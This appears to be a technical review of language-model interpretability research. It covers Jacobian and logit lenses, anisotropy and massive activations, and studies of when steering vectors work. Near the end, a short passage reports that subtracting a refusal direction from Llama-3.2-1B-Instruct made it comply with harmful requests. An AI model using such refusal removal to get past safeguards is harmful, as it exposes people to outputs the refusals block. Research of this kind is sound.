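The span of the J-lens vectors is little use for separating a word-like part of the state from an orthogonal remainder, because the vectors span nearly the whole stream. There is one vector for every token, far more than the stream has dimensions, and they are built from the rows of W_U, which span all or almost all of the stream in most models. If J̄_l is invertible, the J-lens vectors span as many dimensions as those rows do. When that is the full width of the stream, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

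In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, a small subspace contains most of the variation among the J-lens vectors. At the start of the middle band, the vectors spread across most of the residual stream.

Any state is therefore a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, usually in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space by how few vectors a state needs. It contains every state of the form

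c_1 v_1 + … + c_k v_k, with every c_i ≥ 0

where v_1 to v_k are any k of the J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones. A state's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which the researchers approximate with a search algorithm, and its non-J-space component is whatever remains.

A two-dimensional example shows how the J-space differs from an ordinary subspace. If three tokens have the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k = 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines from the origin. The nearest point in it to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1), the J-lens vector of the second token. So the "non-J-space" part of a state can itself lie in the J-space, and adding two points in the J-space can give a point outside it. With k = 2, the cones cover the whole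 plane.

The result depends on k, so the choice of k needs justification. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of a state until the next one helped less than a random vector would. The median number of vectors added was about 25 in the middle band of Sonnet 4.5's layers and close to zero in the first third.

At that level of sparsity, the J-space component explained at most 10% of the variance of the states beyond what random vectors explained. This is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions, and it indicates little about how much the component affects the model. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens weights heavily can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

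### Replications on open models

The basic readouts also appear in other models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an interactive demonstration, shows "spiders" as the top J-lens entry when a Qwen model correctly answers the spider question without writing out its reasoning. The site has also published lenses for Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models. *The Jacobian lens* reports partly reproducing the readouts in a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B that included swaps. On some prompts, however, swapping the intermediate step worked about as well as swapping the answer, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

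Most of this evidence is a few readouts, so it is weaker than the measurements on Sonnet 4.5. It shows that the J-lens can find unspoken words in quite different models, but it doesn't show that the bands fall at the same depths.

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 in an independent test with 60 prompts, which measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to choose. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for that token stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in the early layers. In GPT-2 Medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two were nearly equal at the other. Computing the J-lens's average over more text did not help. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved its ranks by up to a factor of 20, but the logit lens still did better.

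Some of the logit lens's success came from the offset of the final LayerNorm, which both lenses add and which by itself raises the scores of common tokens. Removing the offset worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer of GPT-2 Small from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so the logit lens still did better.

This part of the result counts less against the J-lens than it seems to, because predicting the next token is the tuned lens's objective, and through most of Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens is worse at it than the logit lens too. A second result counts more against it. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens typically gave the tokens one to five positions later several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did, even though it averages over later positions and so might be expected to anticipate tokens further ahead well. In GPT-2 Medium, its disadvantage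 was greater for the more distant tokens than for the nearest.

Neither test measured whether the J-lens recovers unspoken intermediate steps, as it does in Claude and Gemma. GPT-2 may also be too small to perform many such steps. Its tied matrix alone does not explain the failure, because Gemma has one too. The J-lens seems to forecast poorly in GPT-2, but whether it can find hidden steps there will remain unknown until someone runs the intermediate-step tests on small models.

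### Unreadable early layers

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers is so hard to read. The model may not yet have formed any content that it could put into words. Or the content may be there in a form that the J-lens can't translate, because so many blocks remain and their effects vary too much between contexts for an average to capture.

A lens can return noise even when a state contains information. The first state, for example, is the current token's embedding vector, so anyone can identify the token by looking the vector up in the embedding matrix. The early layers are also partly readable through the J-lens. In the experiment with mixed countries, the name of an unmixed country began to appear within a few layers, well before layer 38.

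The noise shows that few directions at those depths affect particular words consistently enough for the effect to remain after averaging, but it is not evidence that the other directions have no effect on behaviour. Everything the model takes from the prompt passes through the early layers, and the dark swaps that nearly eliminated copying in Qwen3-8B worked in windows starting as early as layer 4.

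## Uneven variance, outlier coordinates and privileged bases

The lenses measure how directions relate to words. Researchers also compare directions by how much internal states vary along them, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the direction along which a set of states varies most, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In language models, a few directions often account for most of the variance. These directions do not necessarily have the most influence on the output, and the thousands of others may also have substantial influence.

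### Anisotropy and privileged bases

States are anisotropic if they cluster around a few directions instead of spreading evenly. A simple test is to average the cosine similarity between the states of unrelated words. This average would be close to zero if the states pointed evenly in all directions.

A model has a privileged basis if its coordinates, the individual entries in the list of numbers that makes up a state, behave unlike random directions, for instance if a handful hold far larger values than the rest. In principle, no coordinate of the residual stream should be special. If every state were rotated in the same way, and every matrix were adjusted to undo the rotation when it reads from the stream and reapply it when it writes, the model's outputs would be exactly the same. This is because a rotation preserves a state's length, and RMSNorm depends only on that length, apart from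 learned weights that the next matrix can absorb. *Finding the Uncertainty Vector in GPT2 Scale Transformers* identifies coordinate 275 of one model as an exception.

Anisotropy and a privileged basis can each occur without the other. States may cluster around a direction to which every coordinate contributes a little, which is anisotropy without a privileged basis. Neither property determines what W_U suppresses. Rotating the residual stream rotates the singular directions of W_U along with the features and leaves the singular values unchanged, so a feature lies in the dark subspace to the same extent as before.

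### A coordinate that dominates everything except the logits

Suppose a state has two coordinates and the model has no normalisation. The rows of W_U are (0.001, 1) for "tea" and (−0.001, −1) for "gravel". Four texts produce these states:

| Text | State | Logit of "tea" minus logit of "gravel" | Probability of "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (90, 1) | 2.18 | 90% |
| 2 | (110, 1) | 2.22 | 90% |
| 3 | (90, −1) | −1.82 | 14% |
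| 4 | (110, −1) | −1.78 | 14% |

Every pair of states has a cosine similarity above 0.999, although texts 1 and 3 lead to opposite predictions. The first principal component is the first coordinate, which accounts for 99% of the variance. But moving that coordinate across its whole range changes the logit difference by 0.04, compared with 4 for the second coordinate.

A common remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The four states then become (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Text 1 now has a similarity of zero both to text 2, which leads to the same prediction, and to text 3, which leads to the opposite one. Standardising stops a large coordinate from dominating the others, but it doesn't show which coordinates matter to the output.

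A final RMSNorm would give the first coordinate some influence through the normalisation scale. Raising that coordinate from 90 to 110 would weaken the second coordinate's effect by about 18%.

### From crowded states to the Adam optimiser

In 2019 Ethayarajh found anisotropy in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Randomly chosen words had far more similar states than an even spread would produce, and their average cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer was close to 1. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates, often only one to three, dominated such similarity measures, while the models' behaviour depended mostly on other coordinates. The high similarity was therefore of little use for understanding how the models distinguished texts, as in the example with "tea" and "gravel".

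This left open why single coordinates stand out at all. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. It confidently ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

Adam divides the update to each parameter by a running average of the size of that parameter's past gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, plain gradient descent takes the step (3, 1), while Adam's first step is (1, 1), because it divides each entry by its own size. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, compute the step, and rotate back, gradient descent gives (3, 1) again, but Adam gives (1.41, 0).

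Caples and Neuhaus followed up this hypothesis in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They point out that stochastic gradient descent produces the same model if a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, whereas Adam produces a different one. In a later comment, Caples explains that gradient descent does not push features out of alignment with the coordinates, and that a model trained with it lacks a privileged basis only because a random starting point is very unlikely to have one. Caples therefore guesses that a privileged basis created by Adam would survive a switch to gradient descent.

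Adam can explain why the outliers fall on individual coordinates rather than on directions that mix several coordinates. It is less clear how Adam's unequal treatment of the axes leads features to line up with them. Adam also doesn't explain why the values in those coordinates stay so large, since any later layer could subtract them.

### Why massive activations persist

Researchers call the most extreme of these values massive activations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count a coordinate as massive if its absolute value ever exceeds five times the median for the same state. They trained three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, whose states have between 768 and 2,560 coordinates. Each model had between five and ten massive coordinates, and the largest values ranged from 280 to 3,920.

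Their explanation, introduced earlier, is that attention and MLP blocks write to these coordinates freely but respond weakly to what is already there. They score each matrix A on each coordinate k:

score = 1 / (1 + r_k)

Here r_k is the squared length of A's response to coordinate k, divided by the average for all coordinates. A matrix that ignores the coordinate scores 1, and one that treats it like any other scores 0.5. For matrices that write to the stream, the score instead uses the squared weights that lead to the coordinate. The table shows the typical score for massive coordinates in the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model, using the highest-scoring layer for each coordinate. It also gives that score as a strength relative to the average coordinate.

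| Matrix | Score | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the stream: values | 0.75 | 58% |
| Reads the stream: queries | 0.65 | 73% |
| Reads the stream: MLP input | 0.63 | 77% |
| Reads the stream: keys | 0.55 | 90% |
| Writes to the stream: attention output | 0.51 | 98% |
| Writes to the stream: MLP output | 0.49 | 102% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the weak response "read-blindness", which is too strong a word for a matrix that still responds at 58% of the usual strength. But the evidence is impressively consistent. In all four models, nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate for values, queries and MLP inputs. Normalisation doesn't explain the weak response, because the massive coordinates were still larger than average after it.

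An MLP can enlarge a coordinate without reading that coordinate's current value. In the type of MLP these models use, the amount added to coordinate k is roughly

λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised state, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a gain. The direction s need not point along coordinate k. The typical gain for massive coordinates was 2.19, so a state with a component of 10 along s would add about 219. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the updates also tended to have the same sign as the value already in the coordinate, which made it larger still.

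An earlier account by Shangwen Sun and co-authors explained the massive coordinates mainly by these amplifying MLPs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues followed the same coordinates through training and found that the weak response clearly separated the future massive coordinates from the others by step 2,300 of 20,000, whereas the high gain did so only by step 4,500. This order doesn't prove that one caused the other.

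To test whether massive activations require a weak response in any one matrix, they trained three more versions of the 1.28-billion-parameter model. Two used value matrices that respond equally to every direction, frozen in one version and trainable in the other. Both still developed massive activations, with maximum values of 2,080 and 2,120, compared with 2,270 in the original, and their query and MLP matrices still responded weakly. The third used frozen MLP input matrices that respond about equally to every coordinate. Its largest value fell to 681, but it had 11 massive coordinates, one more than the original. So no single matrix is responsible. However, each version had only one training run, and freezing matrices also removes some of the model's ability to learn.

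These scores don't cover W_U, so they don't show whether the massive coordinates lie in the dark subspace. Cancedda's results for the attention sink suggest that these coordinates do lie there in LLaMA2 13B.

### Dividing the state around the predicted token

Guda uses "privileged" in a broader sense, for a direction that changes with the text. This is the row of W_U for the token that the model is about to predict. Guda studied how states are arranged around it in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. At each layer, the method splits the state at the prompt's last token into four perpendicular parts:

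h = P + D + S + F

P is the state's component along the predicted token's unembedding row. Guda removes P from every prompt's state and applies PCA to what is left. D is the part of the state in the first few principal components, S is the part in the next few, and F is the remainder, which spans about 99% or more of the dimensions.

The number of components in D and S depends on an effective dimension called the participation ratio. If the variances along the principal components are λ_1, λ_2 and so on, it is

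(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Ten equal variances give 10. The four states in the "tea" and "gravel" example, with variances of 100 and 1, give 1.02.

The first set of prompts contained 14 questions with one-token answers, and each question was worded in 16 ways. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the effective dimension averaged 4.0 for D and 10.5 for S. D, S and P together had fewer than 20 dimensions, and this number did not grow with the width of the state, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda calls this narrow region the "prediction interface" and argues that the linear readout keeps it narrow.

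These numbers reflect the prompts more than the readout. Fourteen questions can differ from one another along at most 13 dimensions, however wide the model is. On 96 story openings, the effective dimension of D alone rose to 13.6 on average and 23.4 in Mixtral. In a post about the work, Guda reports that rewording the questions hardly changed the effective dimension, while varying their content more, with the number of questions fixed, raised it substantially. The effective dimension of the remainder, F, did not grow with width either. It ranged from 33 to 65, and the two widest models were near the middle. This makes it less likely that the readout in particular keeps D and S narrow.

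### Rotating the parts

To find out what each part does, Guda rotated it at random while ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 of the story openings, always picking the most likely token. Guda applied the rotation at about 70% of each model's depth and at every generated token, which changed the part's direction but not its length. The table compares the resulting outputs with the normal ones. The average position of the first changed token counts from 0 and leaves out texts that did not change.

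| Rotated directions | Number of directions | First changed token | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.2 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.6 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest-variance part of F | 33–51 | 6.5 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Directions along which F changes from token to token | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | – | 2.2% | 92.3% |
| Random directions | 12 | 22.9 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

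When a prompt described a spacecraft emerging from hyperspace, Llama 8B normally continued the story. With D rotated, its output began with a statement about making sure it understood the context. With S rotated, its first 31 tokens were the same as usual, and then the story changed slightly.

The most damaging rotation was inside the remainder. It scrambled the directions along which F changes during generation, and made the output incoherent in every case in six models and in 59% to 98% of cases in the other four. In another experiment, Guda replaced F at each step with its value from one step earlier. This changed the text by the second token at the latest for every tested prompt in all ten models. Inserting the current F by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause the differences.

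The models could undo some other changes. Guda rotated D once, in an early layer, to more than 100 degrees from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, D was back within two degrees of that direction in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers. The KL divergence in the next-token probabilities was only 0.05, so a single early intervention would have made D look almost irrelevant.

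A single early scramble of F had a far greater effect, with a KL divergence of 2.85. Halving F gave only 0.05, which Guda takes as evidence that its direction matters much more than its size. But scrambling is also a larger change, since it moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by half its length. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so this accounts for a factor of about 8 in the roughly 60-fold difference in KL divergence. Normalisation probably accounts for more. If F makes up most of the state's length, halving it is close to shrinking the whole state, which the next normalisation largely undoes.

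### What "near the prediction" means

Guda describes D and S as close to the prediction and F as distant from it. In the post, Guda explains that "proximity" means a part's rank by variance after P is removed. All three parts are exactly perpendicular to the predicted token's row. No one has tested whether D and S line up with the rows of the competing tokens, so it is not known whether they have an unusually strong effect on the logits through W_U.

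F is also not the part of the state that W_U ignores. In the "tea", "coffee" and "gravel" matrix used earlier, the row for "tea" is (2.1, 1.9). A step of length 1 perpendicular to this row leaves the logit of "tea" unchanged but can raise the logit of "coffee" by 0.28. If the two tokens were nearly tied, this would change the prediction. In a real model, F contains most of what distinguishes a hundred thousand other tokens, along with most of the dark subspace. The experiments show that a model cannot generate text without an up-to-date F, but they don't show which directions in F are responsible.

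The angles also need a baseline. Averaged over layers, the predicted token's row was 83.8 degrees from the main axes of variance on the questions, 86.7 degrees on the story openings and 85.8 degrees on a more varied third set. Guda interprets this as a sign that models keep most of their variance away from the readout. But in high dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. For two random directions in d dimensions, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the typical absolute cosine as

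√(2 / (πd))

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of 0.012 with a single axis, or an angle of 89.3 degrees. The predicted token's row is closer than that to the main variance, since its angle of 83.8 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.108, more than eight times as large.

Chance gives smaller angles when a direction is compared with several axes together. The cosine between a random direction and the space spanned by k axes is typically about √(k/d). With d = 4,096, this gives angles of 88.2 degrees for 4 axes, 85.8 for 22 and 83.7 for 50. The measured average angles are therefore smaller than chance would give, or roughly equal, unless the number of axes is large. In the last layer, the angle on the questions fell to about 73 degrees, while chance would give 77 degrees even with 200 axes. The results are not evidence that models turn their variance away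 from the prediction.

A comparison with ordinary PCA gives a better argument for using the predicted token as a reference point. Guda measured how tightly the prompts' states cluster within each part, and found the most clustering in D and the least in F. Dividing the state by variance alone, without first removing P, reproduced on average 80% of this difference on the questions, 71% on the story openings and 46% on the third set. Removing P evidently increases this difference, especially for varied prompts. However, the two methods also construct their parts differently, and Guda did not try removing another token's row or a random direction, either of which might give the same result.

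Another of Guda's findings may come from the arithmetic of the method. Within F, prompts from the same group (the same question, for example) were less similar to each other than prompts from different groups in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. D and S contain the largest differences between prompts, which in these sets are largely differences between groups. If removing D and S completely removed the differences between group averages, the deviations left within each group would sum to zero, and in a group of two they would be exactly opposite.

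This effect should weaken as groups get larger, and the results are consistent with that. In the highest-variance part of F, the average effect size was 0.44 with 4 prompts per group, 0.25 with 8 and 0.15 with 16. Guda attributes the trend to how varied the prompts are, but the most varied set also had the smallest groups. Shuffling the group labels would not show which explanation is right, because the arithmetic effect depends on real differences between groups. A better test would use one set of prompts to find D and S and another to measure similarity.

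### Variance, readout and effect

Variance, readout strength and causal effect can give three different rankings of the same directions. In the "tea" and "gravel" example, the first coordinate has 99% of the variance but almost no direct readout. If we add an MLP just before W_U that subtracts 3 from the second coordinate whenever the first is above 100, Text 2's state changes from (110, 1) to (110, −2), and the probability of "tea" falls from 90% to 2%. The first coordinate now has a large effect on the prediction, although W_U and the variance of the state entering the MLP are unchanged.

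Variance helps to show how far a direction's value normally moves, and so how large a realistic intervention should be. But it depends on which texts and positions are sampled. The directions whose rotation made text incoherent vary strongly from one generated token to the next, but PCA on the last tokens of different prompts had put them in F. A component may also be nearly constant and still be essential, like the vector behind the attention sink.

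High variance also makes a direction's effect look larger in a rotation experiment. Rotating D moves the state further than rotating 12 random directions, because the state has larger components in D. Guda acknowledges that the random rotation is not a clean control. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of directions that W_U reads strongly and weakly, and move the state equally far along each set. Kuleshova and colleagues' copying experiments came closer to this by using a matched control.

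## Does vocabulary alignment predict which directions steer a model?

Some steering vectors reliably change a model's behaviour and others do almost nothing, and researchers usually find out which by trial and error. If directions affect behaviour mainly through W_U, their alignment with the vocabulary should predict how well they steer. Two studies from April 2026 tested versions of this prediction with the logit lens and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

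### Predicting success with the logit lens

For *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) wrote 25 families of prompts. Each family has two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and roughly equal numbers of prompts for each. At every layer, Billa recorded how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer first.

To steer towards "Europe", for example, one subtracts the average state on prompts whose answer is "Asia" from the average state on prompts whose answer is "Europe", then adds the difference to the states on the "Asia" prompts at the same layer. Billa measured success by the rise in the probability of the target answer.

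In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, families with a higher peak lens accuracy tended to have a larger best steering effect. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 to 0.91 across up to 24 families. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Answers | Peak lens accuracy | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
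| he / she | 0.50 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.49 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| ancient / modern | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Much of the correlation comes from families in which neither the lens nor steering works. Among families with a peak lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. It stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, though each of these figures is based on only 10 to 14 families.

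The softmax may explain part of what remains. Raising a token's logit by 2 increases its probability to 65% if it started at 20%, but only to 0.07% if it started at 0.01%. If the prompts make "Europe" and "Asia" likely next words, the lens will often rank one of them first, and steering can easily shift probability between them. If the prompts make some other word likely, both measures will be close to zero, even if the vector changes the logits just as much.

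Lens accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the state separates the two answers. A lens that always gave the same one of the two words would be right about half the time, and no family in Gemma-2-2B scored higher.

The "even" and "odd" family is the clearest exception to the correlation. The lens gives the right word on 27% of its prompts, but steering hardly works. When Billa applied the final normalisation and W_U to the steering vector itself, the target word "odd" ranked below 13,000th among about 256,000 tokens. The vector's length was also only 14, compared with 113 for the continent vector, so it moved the state much less.

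Applying W_U to the steering vector tests vocabulary alignment more directly than applying it to the unsteered state. In three models, the target token's score in this test had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect. The vector's alignment therefore predicts success in these families, though slightly less well than lens accuracy.

The prediction depends on the matched design. Across families with different numbers of answers and different prompt formats, the correlation was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The higher figure may therefore not apply when predicting how easy it is to steer an arbitrary new concept.

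Billa also used the lens to choose which layer to steer at. In five more varied families, including arithmetic and geography, lens accuracy and the steering effect rose together across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. But both tend to rise with depth, and the correlation was 0.51 when Billa pooled the families and controlled for layer number. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, without using the lens, achieved at least 79% of the best possible effect in every family.

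The tuned lens makes answers readable two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but it was a worse guide to which layer to steer in four of the five families. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer it indicated gave only 47% of the best effect. Evidently, an answer can be readable with a suitable translation at a layer where adding the corresponding vector does little.

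### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", it is likely to continue with "dry". A function vector is a direction that makes the model perform such a task without the examples. One way to build one is to average the model's state at the last token of prompts with examples, then subtract the average for the same prompts without them.

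In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built function vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and capital cities. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf added each vector to the last token of new prompts without examples, trying many layers and strengths. An output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in it, usually within five tokens.

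For comparison, Nadaf applied the logit lens to the same kind of prompts without steering and recorded how often the first token of the answer was among the top ten. Steering and the lens each counted as successful if their best score exceeded 10%. Nadaf expected to find tasks whose answers the lens could read but the vectors could not produce. Instead, the 72 combinations of task and model came out as follows:

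| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten cases is capital cities in base Llama-3.1-8B. With the best template, a vector added at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. The capital appeared in the lens's top ten on at most 5.6% of the unsteered prompts at any layer.

The lens scores come from runs in which the model was not doing the task, which helps explain this result. Without examples or steering, the model named the right capital only 8% of the time. After the last block, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so it can't show an answer that the model isn't about to give. The result shows that steering can produce an answer that the lens couldn't read beforehand, but it doesn't show that the answer reaches the output without passing through W_U.

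Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs. In Mistral, the answers usually became readable. For example, lens accuracy on the colours of objects rose from 1% to 92% in the instruction-tuned version. In the base version of Llama, however, lens accuracy on capitals was still at most 8%.

Nadaf suggests that the Llama and Gemma vectors work by changing attention or MLP activity, without writing anything the lens can decode. That may be true of the middle layers, but anything the model outputs must show up in the logits after the last block. Much of the gap between 88% and 8% probably comes from the scoring, since an output such as "the city of Paris" counts as correct even if "Paris" was not among the ten most likely next tokens.

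The scoring affects other cases too. Three of the ten involve naming the first letter of a word, and an output that just repeated the word would contain that letter. In two of the three opposite cases, where the lens succeeds and steering fails, the task was to reverse the sentiment of a phrase. For this task, Nadaf used a different lens test with only two options, positive and negative, so guessing would easily pass the 10% threshold.

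Nadaf ran two further checks to see whether a better reading method would find the missing answers. The first used a simplified tuned lens, which made the answer readable in only one of 14 cases (Nadaf counted cases slightly differently for this check). But this lens can only rescale and shift each coordinate of the state separately, so it can't correct for a word lying along a different direction in an early layer than in the final layer. That mismatch is the main reason the logit lens fails in early layers.

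The second check used small neural networks trained to predict the answer from the unsteered state. As a control, Nadaf trained identical networks on randomly reassigned answers. The networks trained on the correct answers clearly outperformed the controls in five of the ten cases, so the states in those cases carried information about the answer. In three of the other five, the task was to name an object's colour. There were only about eight colours, so a network could put nearly all of them in its top ten without any information about the object. The test could therefore hardly have detected information about the answer in these three cases, even if it was present.

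The experiments do not establish Nadaf's claim that the newly readable answers lie in subspaces orthogonal to W_U. A trained network can also succeed where the logit lens fails because the answer lies along a direction that W_U maps strongly to another word, or because the information is spread across several directions.

### One word or a whole task

The main results of the two studies are compatible, because the vectors do different jobs.

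| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Average state for one answer minus the average for others | Average state with examples minus the average without |
| Aim | Make one chosen word more likely | Make the model perform a task on any input |
| Strength | The difference itself | The best of several multiples from 0.5 to 5 |
| Success | Rise in the next token's probability | Correct answer anywhere in a short output |
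| Best layers | 22 to 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, for the five varied families | On average about 11 of 32 in Llama, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma |

If the normalisation scale stays fixed, adding a fixed vector v after the last block changes the logits by the same amount, W_U v, on every prompt. That is enough to make "Europe" more likely, but a function vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" after "France" and "Rome" after "Italy". A late vector could raise the logits of all capitals together, but it can't raise only the right one for each prompt. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" both have a logit of 1 and "the" has a logit of 5. Adding 5 to both capitals' logits puts them ahead of "the" but leaves them tied, so the right capital comes first only if its logit was already higher than the other's.

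A vector added at layer 4 of Llama has no such limit, because the later blocks can combine it with the name of the country, so it needs to represent only something like "give the capital". This fits Nadaf's finding that the function vectors made little sense after applying the final normalisation and W_U. Even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Averaged over tasks, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. The first-letter vector in Llama was a partial exception, since about 82% of its top tokens were single characters.

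Nadaf's headline figures exaggerate how early function vectors work. The paper says that adding them works best at layers 2 to 8 and that answers become readable at layers 28 to 32, but these ranges describe four tasks chosen for a plot. The averages in the paper's table are later. When the answer eventually became readable through the lens, it first did so a median of 12 layers after the best steering layer, which is still a substantial gap.

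The studies conflict over Billa's proposed general rule that a vector built from a difference of averages fails to steer a model when the information is present in the state but not aligned with the output. Nadaf built function vectors this way, and they work at layers where the logit lens decodes nothing. The rule may hold for vectors that separate one answer from another, but it does not hold for vectors that set a task.

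Billa's own experiment with refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct doesn't test the rule either. Subtracting a refusal vector at layer 13 of 16 made the model comply with harmful requests. Across layers, the steering effect correlated at 0.945 with how well the vector separated harmful from harmless requests, but this separation is measured within the state, without using W_U.

Neither study measures how much of a steering vector lies along the singular directions of W_U with large singular values and how much lies along those with small ones, so neither shows whether orthogonality to W_U limits steering. A direct test would split each vector into these two parts, scale them to the same length, and steer with each separately at the same layer.

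### Removing a word from a steering vector

A more limited version of such a test removes a single word's direction from a steering vector. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, tried this on a vector that makes models explain things by analogy, built by comparing prompts that asked for an analogy with prompts that asked for a literal explanation of the same topics. At more than twice its normal strength, the vector made the output degenerate. Xu traced this to the vector's component along the row of W_U for "Imagine", a common way to open an analogy, and subtracted that component.

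The subtraction shortened the vector by 1% to 5%, which means the removed component was 14% to 31% as long as the original vector. Two random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions typically overlap by about 1%, so the original vector was unusually well aligned with "Imagine".

The remaining part of the vector still steered the model. Another language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on their use of analogy, their fluency and how well they answered the question. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the analogy rating from 2.74 to 3.53 and a combined score from 3.22 to 3.94. Random vectors of the same length left the combined score unchanged. Steering also raised the combined score in the other six instruction-tuned models, by 0.15 to 0.81. At normal strengths, the original vector and the shortened one performed about equally well.

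The vector therefore doesn't depend on promoting "Imagine" directly. It may still promote "like", "picture" or "similar", because Xu removed only one of Gemma's roughly 256,000 token directions. Removing all of them wouldn't be a workable test, because in most models that would leave little or nothing of the vector.

Xu also compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and concluded that the analogy direction is present but "behaviorally inert" in the Gemma-2 base models, whose combined scores under steering never exceeded 1.88. However, these models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for answering the question in every condition, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, which one low rating pulls down sharply. A base model could therefore have started using analogies and still scored badly.

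The change in next-token probabilities is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't require the model to follow instructions. At the best layer, steering changed these probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.018 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 0.094 in the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that steering has a weaker effect on the base model, but not that it has no effect. Steering still improved the explanations in the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, where the KL divergence was only 0.004 at the best layer.

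### Fixed vectors near the output

If vectors steered mainly through direct readout by W_U, they should work best in the last layers, where few blocks remain to alter their effect. Billa's results fit this, but a study of more complex behaviour found the reverse.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained steering vectors instead of computing them from averages. They froze the original models and trained the vectors to make these models imitate versions that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Each chosen layer had one vector, which was the same for every input and token position. With these vectors, the original models recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

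Vectors that Cai and colleagues trained at a single layer worked well in the early and middle layers but less well in the late layers, near the output. The late-layer vectors stopped improving early in training, although their gradients were about as large as those in the early layers. Changing the weights of the same late layers still worked, so the choice of layer alone does not explain the weaker results.

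The problem was the fixed vector. When Cai and colleagues let its strength vary with the state at each token but kept its direction the same, results improved at all four late layers they tested. A version with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not produce the same improvement.

A fixed vector added near the output favours much the same tokens everywhere, as a late vector for capitals does, which helps little in solving a mathematics problem. For this kind of behaviour, the layers with the most direct readout were the worst place to add a fixed vector.

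Cai and colleagues also found that only 1% to 2% of the trained vectors' squared length lay in the tenth of directions along which states vary most, compared with 10% for a random vector. This result concerns only variance, so the vectors may still lie along directions that W_U weights strongly.

### Many vectors with the same effect

If many unrelated vectors produce the same behaviour, the vocabulary alignment of any one of them may be weak evidence of how the model produces it. Cai and colleagues looked for such vectors by training a sequence of them on science questions, requiring each new vector to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones at every layer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 67.5% with the first vector and 62.0% with the eighth.

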